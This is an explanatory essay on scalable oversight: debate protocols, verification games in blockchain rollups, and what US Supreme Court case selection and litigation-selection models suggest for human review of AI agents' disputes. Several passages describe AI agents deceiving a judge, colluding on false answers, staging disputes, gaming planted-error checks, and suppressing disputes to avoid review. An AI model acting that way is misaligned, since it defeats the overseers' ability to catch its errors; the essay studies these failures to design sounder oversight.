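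Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculated how little the judge has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). If Alice writes down the result of every operation in a computation of about a million operations, the judge can settle the debate by reading 23 bits, or yes-or-no facts. Twenty identify the operation that Bob disputes, and the other three give its inputs and output. For any question that depends on all of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least about 20 bits.

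These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. They also depend on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call central and say must be tested separately in each setting.

### Flaws that nobody can find

With limited computing power, refuting a lie can be much harder than telling it. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the claim is false, but the test does not reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into intervals and says of each interval that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knows a fast enough way to do that. He has to guess, and he will probably pick an interval that does not contain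 a factor.

Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it appeared in experiments. Refereed delegation avoids this problem because each server has run the whole computation and can identify where the other departs from it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a human could judge. Bob reads all of it and points to one step, and the human checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computing than the task takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The human judgement needed stays constant however long the argument is.

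A constant amount of human review can still be large. Human answers vary, so Alice must predict them. In one example, she reviews the research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because she estimates a 75% chance that a person would find it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study alone, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of ratings grows with the square of K, which measures how much small shifts in people's answers can change the final result. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol would require millions of ratings to settle one objection. The theorem describes how the number of ratings grows, and a practical system would need far fewer.

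Humans judge these debates only during training. After that, users accept Alice's answer as final unless Bob points out a flaw.

Writing out every step is impractical for very large tasks. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore has Alice break her claim into parts and Bob only estimate the probability that each part is true. Alice picks a part where she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there until a human judges one small claim. Suppose Alice has deliberately made an argument in which one of 100 parts is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob can give each part a 99% chance of being true while maintaining that one of them is false. Because Alice doesn't know which part is false, she gains almost nothing by challenging any of his estimates.

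Their theorem implies that successful training leads Alice to answer all but a small fraction of questions correctly. It assumes that she can answer every part of her own honest argument, that each claim has only a few parts, and that the argument is stable. Stability means that if the chance of error in each part is at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, for some small number ρ. If two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies favour it has a ρ of 4. An argument with 99 links has a ρ of 99 if any single broken link defeats it. An argument this fragile will usually lose even when it is true, because the judge cannot tell it from a false one. An earlier version of the theorem contained an error, which three of its authors found and corrected by changing the definition of stability.

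A human rules on only one claim per debate, but the guaranteed reward for honesty can be tiny. It is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters split the claim. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the reward is 1/256, so training might take a great many debates and human rulings.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with random checks. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when most do not. At least 17 of the 66 must then be misdescribed, so if Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her. If checking each paper means splitting it into parts in the same way, and the debate goes three levels deep, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie. About 300 runs, each with one human judgement, would catch it 99% of the time. Checking everything would take 99³, or about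 970,000, judgements.

This guarantee holds for every question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that a protocol that can only ask people questions and record their answers cannot use substantially fewer judgements. Bob's job is closer to a random audit than to an ordinary objection, because he does not have to find a flaw or even suspect one.

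These theorems show that an honest strategy can win, but the agents still have to learn it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that research on debate should centre on learning. Irving and colleagues worried that two honest agents might forget how to spot lies because they never encountered any, and that the first to start lying again would then win for a while.

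### What changes when the agents bargain

For a company to review only disputes, its agents must want opposite outcomes, and at least one must be honest and able to find the other's errors. The question must also break into steps that a person can check, and that person must rule correctly on the last step. When agents bargain with each other, all of these conditions can fail.

A debater gains nothing by letting a lie pass, but a bargaining agent might. Suppose a supplier's agent adds a $1,000 service plan that the buyer does not need. The buyer scores its own agent on how many deals it closes, and refusing the plan might lose the deal. Both agents then prefer the bad deal to no deal, so neither objects, even if they have not conspired, and the buyer wastes $1,000.

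Two servers hired to run the same computation face a similar temptation, since both save effort by agreeing on a made-up answer. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) proposes a large reward for a server that breaks such a pact and reports the truth, which gives each a reason to betray the other. The buyer in the example could likewise pay its agent for reporting unneeded extras. But somebody has to confirm the report before paying, which is easy when the question is whether a sum is wrong and much harder when it is whether a warranty was worth its price.

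The delivery example doesn't guarantee an honest challenger, even if neither agent cheats, because an honest server in refereed delegation gets every step right, and each of these agents is wrong about 10% of deliveries. When both agents give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute to narrow down.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that two AI models will be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful. They prove that a single model can convince a human without an opponent if the result would still hold with a small share of the underlying human answers wrong. The human then needs to check only a random sample of those answers. For example, if a false result required at least 5% of the answers to be wrong, a random sample of 60 would include a wrong one about 95% of the time.

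A timestamp may settle a dispute about a late delivery. But whether a longer warranty made up for a higher price depends on many considerations, and Irving and colleagues are unsure that following a single line of argument gives the right answer in such cases. A halving search would also do little to settle the dispute between the two pricing agents in Xie's model, because both followed the agreed rule and disagreed only about what the machine was worth to the buyer.

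The human judge rules on only one step, so their mistakes do not accumulate over 20 halvings. However, a dishonest agent chooses where to lie, and it does best by choosing the kind of step that people most often get wrong. A judge who is right 95% of the time on average could be right only 60% of the time on the steps that come up. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges, which helps if the judges do not share a bias. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether doubly-efficient debate still works when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

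### When checking does not pay

Some blockchain systems, called optimistic rollups, already treat a result as final unless a validator challenges it within a set period. They process transactions away from the main blockchain and post the results there, and validators rerun the transactions to check them. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, put the market shares of the two most popular rollups, Arbitrum and Optimism, at about 65% and 19%.

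The more people who can challenge a result, the better the odds that one of them is honest. But letting anyone object also lets in people who only want to cause delay. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, published by Cartesi, a company that develops rollup technology, warns that an attacker could join a dispute under many names. In the early protocols based on the work of Canetti and colleagues, every participant must argue separately. If an honest validator had to beat 100 false names in turn, and each contest took a day, the result would be delayed by 100 days.

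The opposite problem is that nobody checks. A validator spends computing power on every check and earns nothing from it if the results are always right. Once validators stop checking, cheating becomes safe. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma. Truebit, a project for checking computations on behalf of blockchains, traces it to a 2015 paper by Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena.

*opML* (2024), which describes a system for running machine-learning models under the same kind of rule, treats the dilemma as a game. Let C be the cost of a check, R the reward for catching a cheat and L the loss from missing one. Checking pays only if the chance of cheating is above

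C / (R + L)

In the delivery example, suppose a check costs the buyer's agent 10 cents and catching a false record is worth $50. The threshold is 0.2%, or 20 of the 10,000 daily deliveries. A supplier that falsified 19 records a day would cost the buyer up to $950, but checking every delivery would cost $1,000.

A heavier fine for cheating does not solve this. It only reduces the checking needed to deter a cheat, and the rate of cheating stays the same, as in the court-auditing model of Cameron and colleagues. *Looking for Attention* (2025) also concludes that the dilemma persists in rollups even with strong penalties for fraud.

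### Planted errors and attention tests

Truebit's white paper, *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), proposes planting errors for verifiers to find. The system forces whoever solves a task to submit a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks, and a verifier who reports the planted error wins a jackpot. Verifiers cannot predict which tasks contain one, so they have a reason to check them all.

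The jackpot has to cover all the checks that find nothing. At 10 cents a check and one planted error per thousand deliveries, it must be at least $100. With 10,000 deliveries a day, the ten jackpots would cost $1,000, the same as checking every delivery. Planted errors therefore don't make checking cheaper, but they ensure the money goes to agents that find something. The white paper also concedes that the size of the jackpot limits the size of the task, because verifiers will not do $5 of work for an average return of 10 cents.

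Verifiers can also cheat by splitting the cost of a single check and all reporting its result. Ten verifiers could then appear to have done ten checks when they had done only one. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping the planted errors and jackpots. Instead, several chosen participants would each have to submit an answer, and a dispute would begin if their answers differed.

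An AI agent might learn what planted errors look like, collect the jackpots for finding them, and overlook real mistakes of other kinds. Planting a bad clause in a real contract would also require a reliable way to remove it before anyone acted on it.

*Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) contrasts Truebit's approach with the attention challenges developed for Arbitrum. Under these challenges, validators risk a penalty for not checking a result, even if it is correct. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) analyses how to pay validators who must prove at random times that they have checked. The company in the delivery example could similarly ask the buyer's agent for the recorded arrival times of a few randomly chosen deliveries, without having to put false records into the system. A correct reply would prove that the agent had opened the file, but an agent that profits from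 closing deals could pass every such test and still accept the $1,000 service plan.

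## How supreme courts choose their cases

The referee in a halving search has to rule on every dispute that reaches it, but the US Supreme Court fully hears fewer than 2% of the cases that parties ask it to review. It mostly chooses cases that raise unsettled questions of law, and declines to review many decisions that may well be wrong. That makes it a risky model for a company that wants its human reviewers to catch mistakes, although parts of its method are worth copying.

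### From the petition to the question

Certiorari begins with a petition from a party to the case, nearly always the loser. The *Rules of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) give the petitioner 90 days from the judgment to file and require a fee and 40 copies. People who cannot afford the fee can ask the Court to waive it. The other side can file a brief arguing against review.

A law clerk, usually a recent graduate, then writes a memo on whether the Court should take the case. According to *Still Questioning Certiorari* (Hartnett, 2025), each justice's office once prepared its own memos, but now a pool of clerks from several offices divides up the petitions, and one memo serves all of those justices. If the memo recommends taking the case, the petition goes on a "discuss list" for the justices' next private conference. The Chief Justice adds any case that seems significant, and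 any other justice can add more. The Court automatically denies any petition that is not on the list by the day before the conference.

The Court has said that it denies roughly 97% of petitions without the justices discussing them together. With 4,000 petitions a year, that would leave about 120 for discussion, so most of the selection relies on written material. If a pool clerk overlooks the importance of a case, several justices may therefore overlook it too. A company would create the same weak point if it had one AI model summarise every dispute for all of its human reviewers.

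The U.S. Supreme Court takes a case if at least four of its nine justices vote to hear it in conference. This "rule of four" lets a minority bring a case before the whole Court, where a majority then decides it. A company with three human reviewers could similarly let any one of them open a case, so that the other two could not block it.

The Court chooses which questions to decide as well as which cases to hear. It can take one of several questions in a petition, reword a question or add its own. In 2019, when it took a case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it told the parties to also argue whether, if the agency's design was unconstitutional, the Court could strike out one clause and leave the rest of the law in force.

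Hartnett points out that a court working this way can answer its question correctly and still get the case wrong. It can uphold a bad judgment because the mistake lay in an issue it declined to hear, or overturn a good one because it ignored a second argument that supported the result. Suppose a human reviewer considers only whether a delivery at 5:05 counts as late, and rules that it does not. The buyer's agent then releases the payment, even though it had also noted that half the goods were missing.

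### The reasons in Rule 10

Rule 10 of the Court's rules lists reasons for granting a petition. One is a conflict over an important matter between two federal courts of appeals, between two states' highest courts, or between a state's highest court and a federal court of appeals. Another is that a lower court has decided an important federal question that the Supreme Court has not settled but should, or has contradicted the Court's own decisions. The Court may also step in when a court of appeals has departed so far from normal procedure that it needs correcting. The Court describes the list as "neither controlling nor fully measuring" its discretion.

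The rule ends by warning petitioners that the Court rarely takes a case to correct "erroneous factual findings or the misapplication of a properly stated rule of law".

In the delivery example, suppose an agent misreads 4:50 p.m. as 6:50 p.m. and wrongly withholds $50,000 for a late delivery. In another case, the two agents disagree about whether a truck has to reach the gate or finish unloading by 5 p.m., with a $20 late fee at stake. Under Rule 10, a human reviewer would probably refuse the first case and take the second. Under the expected-value rule, the first case would take priority unless the question about the gate comes up very often. If the current answer is as likely to be wrong as right, the expected loss is $10 for each delivery it affects, so it would have to affect 5,000 deliveries to equal the $50,000 loss in the first case.

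The Supreme Court can leave ordinary mistakes alone because the loser in a federal case has already had an appeal as of right. Most AI agents have no equivalent of a court of appeals, so a company that adopted the Court's Rule 10 for its human reviewers would first need another way to catch ordinary mistakes such as misread timestamps. For example, a program could compare each verdict with the gate record.

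The Court is also secretive about its choices. Watts (2011), in *Constraining Certiorari Using Administrative Law Principles*, notes that Congress never gave the Court criteria for choosing cases, and that it generally neither explains a refusal nor publishes the votes. Watts compares it with government agencies, which also exercise powers delegated by Congress but usually have to give reasons. Watts does not call for reasons for every denial, but favours publishing the votes and letting more outsiders submit arguments. A company could record its reviewers' votes with almost no effort, and later check whether the cases they refused were less serious than the ones they took.

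### Petitions and grants

The figures below for the 2024 term come from *The Statistics* (2025), the Harvard Law Review's annual count. Those for 2008 come from Watts.

| Term and type of petition | Petitions | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, all | 7,868 | 87 | 1.1% |
| 2024, all | 4,021 | 68 | 1.7% |
| 2024, fee paid | 1,369 | 64 | 4.7% |
| 2024, fee waived | 2,652 | 4 | 0.2% |

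The Court took fewer cases in 2024 than in 2008, yet a petition had a better chance of being accepted, because the number of petitions had fallen by about half. According to Dallas Express' *Path to Supreme Court Narrows as Petitions Drop 56% Since 2006* (2026), much of the decline since 2006 was in petitions from people who could not afford the fees. The share of agent disputes that reach a human may likewise rise simply because agents raise fewer of them.

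Petitions filed with a fee succeeded about 31 times as often as those without. This fits Shavell's theory of appeals, in which a fee discourages people with weak cases. But people who can pay are also more likely to have a good lawyer, and the two effects can't be separated in these figures. Requiring a deposit for agents' objections could likewise keep out a small supplier with a strong case.

In the 2024 term, the US Supreme Court decided 59 certiorari cases with full opinions. It reversed or vacated (cancelled) the lower court's judgment in 44 of them, or 75%, and upheld it in the other 15. Justices often vote to hear a case because they suspect the ruling is wrong. Because of this selection effect, the 75% figure can't be used to estimate how often rulings are wrong in the tens of thousands of appeals that the justices never examine.

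In the same term, the Court vacated 73 judgments by short orders without a full opinion. It usually does this when a newer ruling might change the result, and the lower court then has to reconsider the case. A human reviewer could similarly hold 50 disputes about the gate, rule on one, and return the others to the agents with the ruling attached.

### How the Court moved away from correcting errors

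Until 1891, the US Supreme Court had to decide every case that properly came before it. *Certiorari—Necessary, but Legitimate?* (Grove, 2025) puts its docket in the first half of the nineteenth century at no more than about 250 cases a year. The justices corrected errors case by case. They also travelled the country to sit as judges in lower courts, where they could explain in person how they understood federal law. Few people had printed copies of the Court's opinions, so a judge in a distant state might never read a principle announced in Washington.

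By 1890 the U.S. Supreme Court's docket had grown to more than 1,800 cases, about four times what its members thought they could handle, according to *Which Splits?*, an analysis of the Court's choice of cases since 1925. In 1891 Congress created regional courts of appeals and made many of their decisions final. It also gave the Supreme Court certiorari, the power to choose cases for review, as a fallback in case those courts were careless.

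The decisive change was the Judiciary Act of 1925, known as the Judges' Bill because the justices helped to write it. Hartnett describes how Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, campaigned for it for more than three years. Taft lobbied Congress and the American Bar Association, and drafted the passage supporting the reform in President Coolidge's address to Congress. The Act let the Court refuse most of the cases it had been obliged to decide, including many that raised constitutional questions. In 1988 Congress removed nearly all the remaining appeals that the Court had to hear.

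The justices assured Congress that they discussed every petition and would review every constitutional question of real merit. Hartnett finds that they have kept only one of their promises, the rule of four, under which the Court hears a case if four justices vote to take it.

Grove describes the result as a move from resolving disputes to declaring law. A court that has to decide every appeal explains the law as it resolves each dispute, whereas one that picks its cases can look for those that raise the questions it wants to answer. Declaring law only works if lower courts learn of the court's decisions and follow them. A company whose agents often ignore or misread new instructions is closer to the early Supreme Court, and would probably do better to correct individual decisions.

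Participants in a *Notre Dame Law Review* symposium on the Act's centenary disagreed about whether a court should have this power. Hartnett doubts that it should. The classic argument for letting judges strike down laws is that they must decide the case in front of them and cannot do so without deciding whether the law is valid. That argument doesn't apply to a court that was free to turn the case away. Hartnett also argues that a court choosing its own agenda is exercising will, when judges are supposed to exercise only judgment.

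Hartnett also objects that certiorari lets the Supreme Court expand the law without dealing with all the consequences. A court that announces a new right would normally face many cases from people who rely on it, but the Supreme Court can leave most of those cases to other courts.

Grove answers the first objection by arguing that certiorari has some democratic legitimacy, because the Constitution lets Congress make exceptions to the Court's duty to hear appeals and elected politicians repeatedly chose to do so. But this defence does not cover powers that judges have created for themselves. Grove also worries that Congress has become too willing to leave important questions to the courts. Other contributors debated whether judges should help write laws about their own powers, and some accepted the Court's new role without objection.

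Grove's argument would justify a company in deciding which of its own agents' mistakes to leave uncorrected, but not in ignoring complaints from a supplier that never agreed to the arrangement. Hartnett's practical objection applies in both cases. A human who rules that reaching the gate is enough, and never sees another delivery, will not find out that drivers now stop at the gate at 4:59 and unload the next morning.

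### How much a disagreement counts

A circuit split occurs when two regional courts of appeals answer the same legal question differently. *Which Splits?* reports that about half of the cases on the Supreme Court's docket involve a split among lower courts, and that a split is the factor researchers most consistently link to the Court's decision to hear a case.

Lawyers know this, so they claim conflicts that do not exist. *Resolving Circuit Splits* (Rinder, 2026) quotes figures from a sample of petitions filed in the 1986 to 1993 terms. More than half of them alleged a conflict, but the clerks thought only 14% of the alleged conflicts were genuine, so an allegation on its own was very weak evidence. A genuine conflict greatly improved a petition's chances. The Court granted about 16% of the petitions that had one, compared with 1.19% of all petitions in a slightly later period, from 1992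 to 2002.

Most splits also remain unresolved. Beim and Rader (2019), in *Legal Uniformity in American Courts*, followed splits that arose between 2005 and 2013 and identified every appeals court and case involved in each one. The Supreme Court resolved 43 of the 136 splits, or about a third, all within three years of their appearance. After that, waiting longer did not make a resolution more likely, and the unresolved splits kept producing lawsuits. The Court was more likely to resolve a split when courts were disagreeing at the same time and more of them were joining in. The sample contains only acknowledged splits, so it cannot be used to estimate how often courts disagree without noticing.

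The Court would struggle to resolve every split even if it wanted to. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) reports that the Court decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms. If half of those cases concerned splits, the Court dealt with about 34 a year. An earlier report in the same series, *The United States Courts of Appeals*, lists 84 splits that arose or widened in 2024 alone and were still unresolved when it was published.

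Rinder stresses that some splits persist because nobody asks the Court to resolve them. *Which Splits?* treats this as a minor limit, because every split has two sides and at least one should want a national ruling. That seems too optimistic when the sums are small. A person who loses $500 because of a split has little reason to pay for a Supreme Court petition, even if thousands of others are losing the same amount. AI agents could reduce this problem, since software can add up small losses across thousands of cases.

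*Which Splits?* uses the reasons given in the Court's opinions to find out which conflicts the Court cares about. The data set contains 6,673 decisions from 1925 to 2021, including 2,273 in which the Court granted review because of a conflict or confusion. The analysis scores 88 terms in the paragraphs that mention certiorari, based on how often they appear and how close they are to phrases such as "we granted certiorari". Terms about interpreting statutes ranked near the top. Tax ranked above the constitution, although several justices have complained that tax cases are dull.

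References to a divided lower court, meaning a notable dissent, also scored highly. This fits the theory that dissents help the justices choose cases, but the method cannot prove it. The Court rarely explains its refusals, so this method cannot show whether refused cases had just as many notable dissents.

As justices came and went, the Court kept resolving much the same types of conflict, but the cases it took because a question was important changed considerably. A company might see the same difference. Reviewers can usually agree on whether two agents gave different answers, but they may disagree widely about what is important, so a trigger based on importance could select different disputes whenever the staff changes.

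### When two judges could send up a question

For much of the nineteenth century, a disagreement between two judges could send a question to the US Supreme Court. After the Judiciary Act of 1802, two judges usually sat together in the federal circuit courts, which were mainly trial courts: a travelling Supreme Court justice and the local district judge. If they disagreed on a point of law, neither could outvote the other. Either party could then have the point written down in a "certificate of division" and sent to the Supreme Court, which had to decide it.

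The Supreme Court received only the disputed point, much as the referee in a halving search receives only the disputed step. The circuit court then applied the Court's answer and dealt with the rest of the case.

A certificate could also bring up questions that no ordinary appeal could reach. Civil appeals from these courts needed a minimum sum at stake, and for most of the century there was no ordinary appeal to the Supreme Court in federal criminal cases. Two judges who agreed but wanted an authoritative answer therefore had a reason to record a disagreement they did not have, and some did. A staged disagreement could produce the same certificate as a real one, so it is hard to tell how often this happened. The number of certificates is only an upper limit on the number of real disagreements that reached the Supreme Court this way.

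In 1872 Congress changed the procedure so that the presiding judge's view prevailed until the case was over. The certificate lost most of its purpose after 1891, when appeals began to go to the new courts of appeals, whose three-judge panels could always form a majority. It disappeared when Congress abolished the old circuit courts in 1911.

Agents could face the same temptation as those judges. Suppose the buyer's agent and the supplier's agent both think reaching the gate is probably enough, but neither is confident. If only a disagreement can reach a human, they must either act on a shared guess or stage a dispute. Staging a dispute would get them an answer, but the dispute rate would no longer show how often agents really differ. It would be simpler to let them report that they agree but are both unsure.

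Federal courts of appeals can still send questions to the Supreme Court on their own initiative, although Hartnett finds that the Court has practically eliminated the practice. *Which Splits?* proposes reviving it. An appeals court would certify any case involving a conflict over the meaning of a statute, and the Supreme Court would have to take the case.

### Courts with other tests

National courts in the European Union refer questions to the EU Court of Justice because of doubt about the law rather than disagreement. When a case depends on the meaning of EU law, any national court can ask the EU court to interpret it. A court whose decision nobody can appeal generally has to ask, unless the answer would not affect the case, the EU court has already given it, or there is no reasonable doubt about it.

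A duty to report doubts works without anyone having to lose a case, file a petition or find a conflicting judgment. Two agents that shared a doubt could report it to a human reviewer in the same way. However, the duty doesn't help when two agents confidently agree on a wrong answer. Few courts look for mistakes that nobody has reported, although Colombia's Constitutional Court receives every judgment in one type of case, which concerns fundamental rights.

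Georgia's supreme court has two criteria that Rule 10 lacks. One of them, according to *Part V · Certified Questions*, an online copy of its rules, is that the court may take an important unsettled question if the question is "likely to recur". The dispute about the gate would be worth a reviewer's time if it met this condition. Like the US Supreme Court, the Georgia court generally refuses to review a case just to correct a mistake.

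The court may also take a case in which the lower court followed one of the supreme court's precedents, if the precedent itself should be reconsidered. Companies similarly need a way to trigger a review of their own instructions. If a company's refund policy is badly written, two agents can apply it perfectly and agree on a result that nobody wanted. Neither has made a mistake that the other could find, but either could report that the policy is producing strange results.

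### What courts have that agents lack

Conflict and recurrence are useful triggers for sending agents' disputes to a human reviewer, and software can measure both better than a court can. A reviewer can use a log of 10,000 deliveries to see how often the two agents gave different answers and which clause they were applying, rather than rely on a petitioner's claim that a conflict exists. The agents could still create a conflict by deliberately giving different answers, as the two judges did.

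A ruling is worth more than a single correction only if others follow it. According to Grove, many American judges and scholars regard a lower court's duty to follow the Supreme Court as absolute. A buyer can write a ruling about the gate into its own agent's instructions, but the supplier's agent has to follow it only if the contract requires this. An agent can also misapply a correct rule, which is the kind of mistake the Supreme Court usually declines to fix.

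Courts of appeals are also independent of one another in a way that copies of one AI model are not.

The Supreme Court also has help from a lawyer it trusts, the Solicitor General, who argues for the US government. Rinder cites research finding that the Solicitor General's office took part in roughly 80% of the Court's cases. The office has sometimes told the Court that a case did not meet the usual criteria, even when a hearing would have helped the government. This candour makes its other requests more believable. An agent could earn similar trust if its objections usually turned out to be justified.

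### Emergency applications

Certiorari is slow. If harm would occur before the Court could rule, a party can apply for an emergency order, most often a stay, which suspends a lower court's decision while the case continues. *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Davis, 2026) treats these applications as a separate docket, which critics often call the shadow docket.

An application normally goes first to the justice responsible for that region, who can decide it alone or refer it to the whole Court. The Court considers how likely the applicant is to win in the end and whether they would suffer harm that a later ruling could not undo. *The Statistics* counts 108 applications in the 2024 term, of which the Court granted 19 (about 18%) and denied 88. That success rate is more than ten times the rate for petitions, but the count leaves out applications that a single justice decided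 alone, so it probably overstates the success rate. Only 1 of 31 applications to postpone an execution succeeded.

Deciding cases quickly has drawbacks. Three of the term's emergency cases ended in opinions without full briefing or oral argument. An order that looks unanimous may not be, because justices can disagree without saying so. A faster route also attracts people who could have used the slower one. Rinder quotes a law professor's finding that by 2019 the Solicitor General was filing an unprecedented number of emergency requests, and that the Court had granted most of what the office asked for.

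An emergency trigger for agents would have to depend on whether an action can be reversed. It is worth pausing an action for a human when

chance of error × loss that nobody could recover later > cost of the delay

Suppose an agent is about to send $50,000 to a new bank account, and 2% of such accounts belong to fraudsters. If the money can't be recovered, the expected loss is $1,000, so a delay that costs $100 is worthwhile. If the bank can reverse the payment within a week, the payment doesn't need to be paused, and the case can join the ordinary queue. Neither calculation depends on whether a second agent objects.

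Anyone who can select an action for review must also be able to pause it. Four justices of the US Supreme Court can agree to hear a prisoner's case, but it takes five to postpone the execution, so the prisoner could die before the Court hears a case it has agreed to take. In *Arthur v. Dunn* (2016), Chief Justice John Roberts provided the fifth vote needed for a stay and described his vote as a courtesy. A company would have the same problem if any reviewer could select a payment for review but only a manager could pause it.

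## What happens when lower decisions are left final

The US Supreme Court turns away about 98 of every 100 petitions, which makes the lower courts' decisions final. Human reviewers of AI agents would leave a similar share of decisions unreviewed. In the delivery example, they rule on 100 cases a day and leave 9,900 unreviewed. The company may want to train its next agents on those unreviewed decisions, or use the 100 reviewed cases to estimate how many of the others are wrong. Experience in courts and benefit agencies shows how both can mislead.

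### A refusal is not an approval

A criminal court in Baltimore fined several radio stations for broadcasting material about a man in custody on a murder charge. Maryland's highest court threw out the convictions on free speech grounds. The state asked the US Supreme Court to review that decision, and the Court declined. Justice Felix Frankfurter explained what a refusal means in *Maryland v. Baltimore Radio Show* (1950). He wrote only for himself, but described a position the Court had stated many times.

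A denial of certiorari means fewer than four justices wanted to hear the case. It carries "no implication whatever regarding the Court's views on the merits". The petition may have come too late, the record may be unclear, or the justices may want more lower courts to consider the question first. The Court does not explain its denials because it lacks the time and because the justices who vote no often have different reasons. In one term that Justice Frankfurter counted, the Court decided 224 cases on the merits and denied 1,189 petitions.

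The trade magazine Broadcasting (1950) nevertheless reported that the Court had "killed" Baltimore's gag rule. The report was right about the effect in Maryland, where the state court's judgment stood. But the question remained open in other states, whose courts were as free to fine radio stations as before.

A company could build the magazine's mistake into its software if it trains its agents on past decisions and marks those that a human reversed as wrong and all the others as right. An unreviewed decision deserves extra trust only if a reviewer would probably have caught a mistake in it. Suppose 90% of decisions are correct, and reviewers open 0.9% of the correct ones and 1.8% of the wrong ones, or about 100 cases in 10,000. A decision that nobody opened is then 90.1% likely to be correct, hardly more than the original 90%, yet the company would be training its agents as if it were certainly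 correct. Even if reviewers opened half of the wrong decisions and none of the correct ones, an unopened decision would be only about 95% likely to be correct.

This kind of training also encourages agents to suppress disputes, because a decision that avoids review scores as well as a correct one. It would also prevent percolation, because agents that treated a reviewer's silence as approval would all copy the first answer to a new question.

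### Why judged cases bunch near the line

The company could avoid this by learning only from cases that a human has decided, but those cases are an unrepresentative sample. Priest and Klein explained why this happens with lawsuits in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984).

Their model places every dispute on a line, according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. For a delivery due by 5 p.m., the line is the arrival time and the standard is 5 p.m. Neither side knows exactly when the truck arrived. Each has its own estimate, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of ten minutes. They go to judgment if

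P<sub>b</sub> − P<sub>s</sub> > (C − S) / J

Here P<sub>b</sub> and P<sub>s</sub> are the buyer's and the supplier's estimates of the chance that the buyer will win. C is the two sides' combined cost of a judgment, S is their combined cost of a settlement, and J is the sum at stake. If the buyer claims $1,000 and a judgment costs $200 more than a settlement, the two estimates have to differ by more than 20 percentage points.

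If the buyer's best guess is 5:00 and the supplier's is 4:50, the buyer puts its chance of winning at 50% and the supplier puts it at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to judgment. If both guesses are 20 minutes earlier, at 4:40 and 4:30, they still differ by ten minutes, but the buyer's chance is about 2% on its own estimate and 0.1% on the supplier's. Neither side would spend $200 over a gap of 2 points, so they settle and the supplier pays almost nothing. They also settle if the guesses are 5:30 and 5:20, but then the supplier pays nearly the whole claim.

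Suppose that, of 1,000 deliveries, 900 were clearly on time and 40 were clearly late. The other 60 came so close to 5:00 that the parties went to judgment, and half of those were late. Overall, 7% of the deliveries were late, but the buyer won 50% of the judgments. If the supplier's service got worse, so that 140 deliveries were clearly late and 800 clearly on time, 17% would be late but the buyer would still win 50% of the judgments, so someone who read only the judgments would not notice the change.

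The model's best-known prediction is that the plaintiffs' success rate at trial approaches 50% as the two sides' estimates become more accurate, regardless of the law or the mix of disputes. It assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake. If losing would also hurt the supplier's reputation, the buyer should win fewer than half of the judgments.

### How well the model has held up

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) reviews which parts of Priest and Klein's theory have held up. Priest and Klein argued from graphs, and nobody published full proofs until 2016. They also took the low US trial rate, about 1%, to mean that 99% of lawsuits settle. Judges dispose of many lawsuits without a trial, however, and a better estimate of the settlement rate is about two-thirds. Litigation is therefore far from the extreme in which the 50% prediction holds, and nearly all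 studies of tried cases find some other figure. But Joel Waldfogel found success rates very close to 50% in types of case where few disputes reached trial, and rates far from 50% where many did.

Economists also objected that one side often knows more than the other. Suppose the supplier knows when its truck arrived, and the buyer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to settle. A late supplier accepts and an on-time supplier refuses, so the judged cases are mostly on-time deliveries, and the buyer loses most of them. Shavell proved in 1996 that any success rate is possible in a model like this. Such a model probably describes agents better than the original does whenever one principal controls the sensors or the logs.

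The claim that judged cases are not a random sample of disputes has survived. Studdert and Mello ran what Klerman and Lee consider perhaps the best test of it. They had experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, both settled and tried. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. Anyone who studied only the trials would have concluded that malpractice claims were weaker than they were.

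Another test uses private criminal prosecutions from the thirteenth century. Judges at first let the parties settle, then began to ignore settlements and take the jury's verdict anyway, so for a time there are verdicts for both settled and litigated cases. Klerman and Lee report that juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the litigated cases and 37% in the settled ones. They also describe the accusers' success rate at trial as low, which does not fit the 82% figure, so the two figures may be the wrong way round. Either way, the two groups were very different. In New York City injury cases, by contrast, one study found that settlements were worth almost exactly as much as the average outcome at trial.

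Priest and Klein were too pessimistic in arguing that success rates reveal nothing about the law or the quality of claims. Siegelman and Donohue expected people to bring weaker employment discrimination suits in recessions, when a new job is harder to find, and the plaintiffs' success rate did fall. A company can therefore watch for changes in how often its reviewers reverse an agent, even though the reversal rate is a poor estimate of how often the agent errs. It would still have to check whether the agent had changed or only the kind of dispute that reached the reviewers.

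### Training a model on reviewed cases

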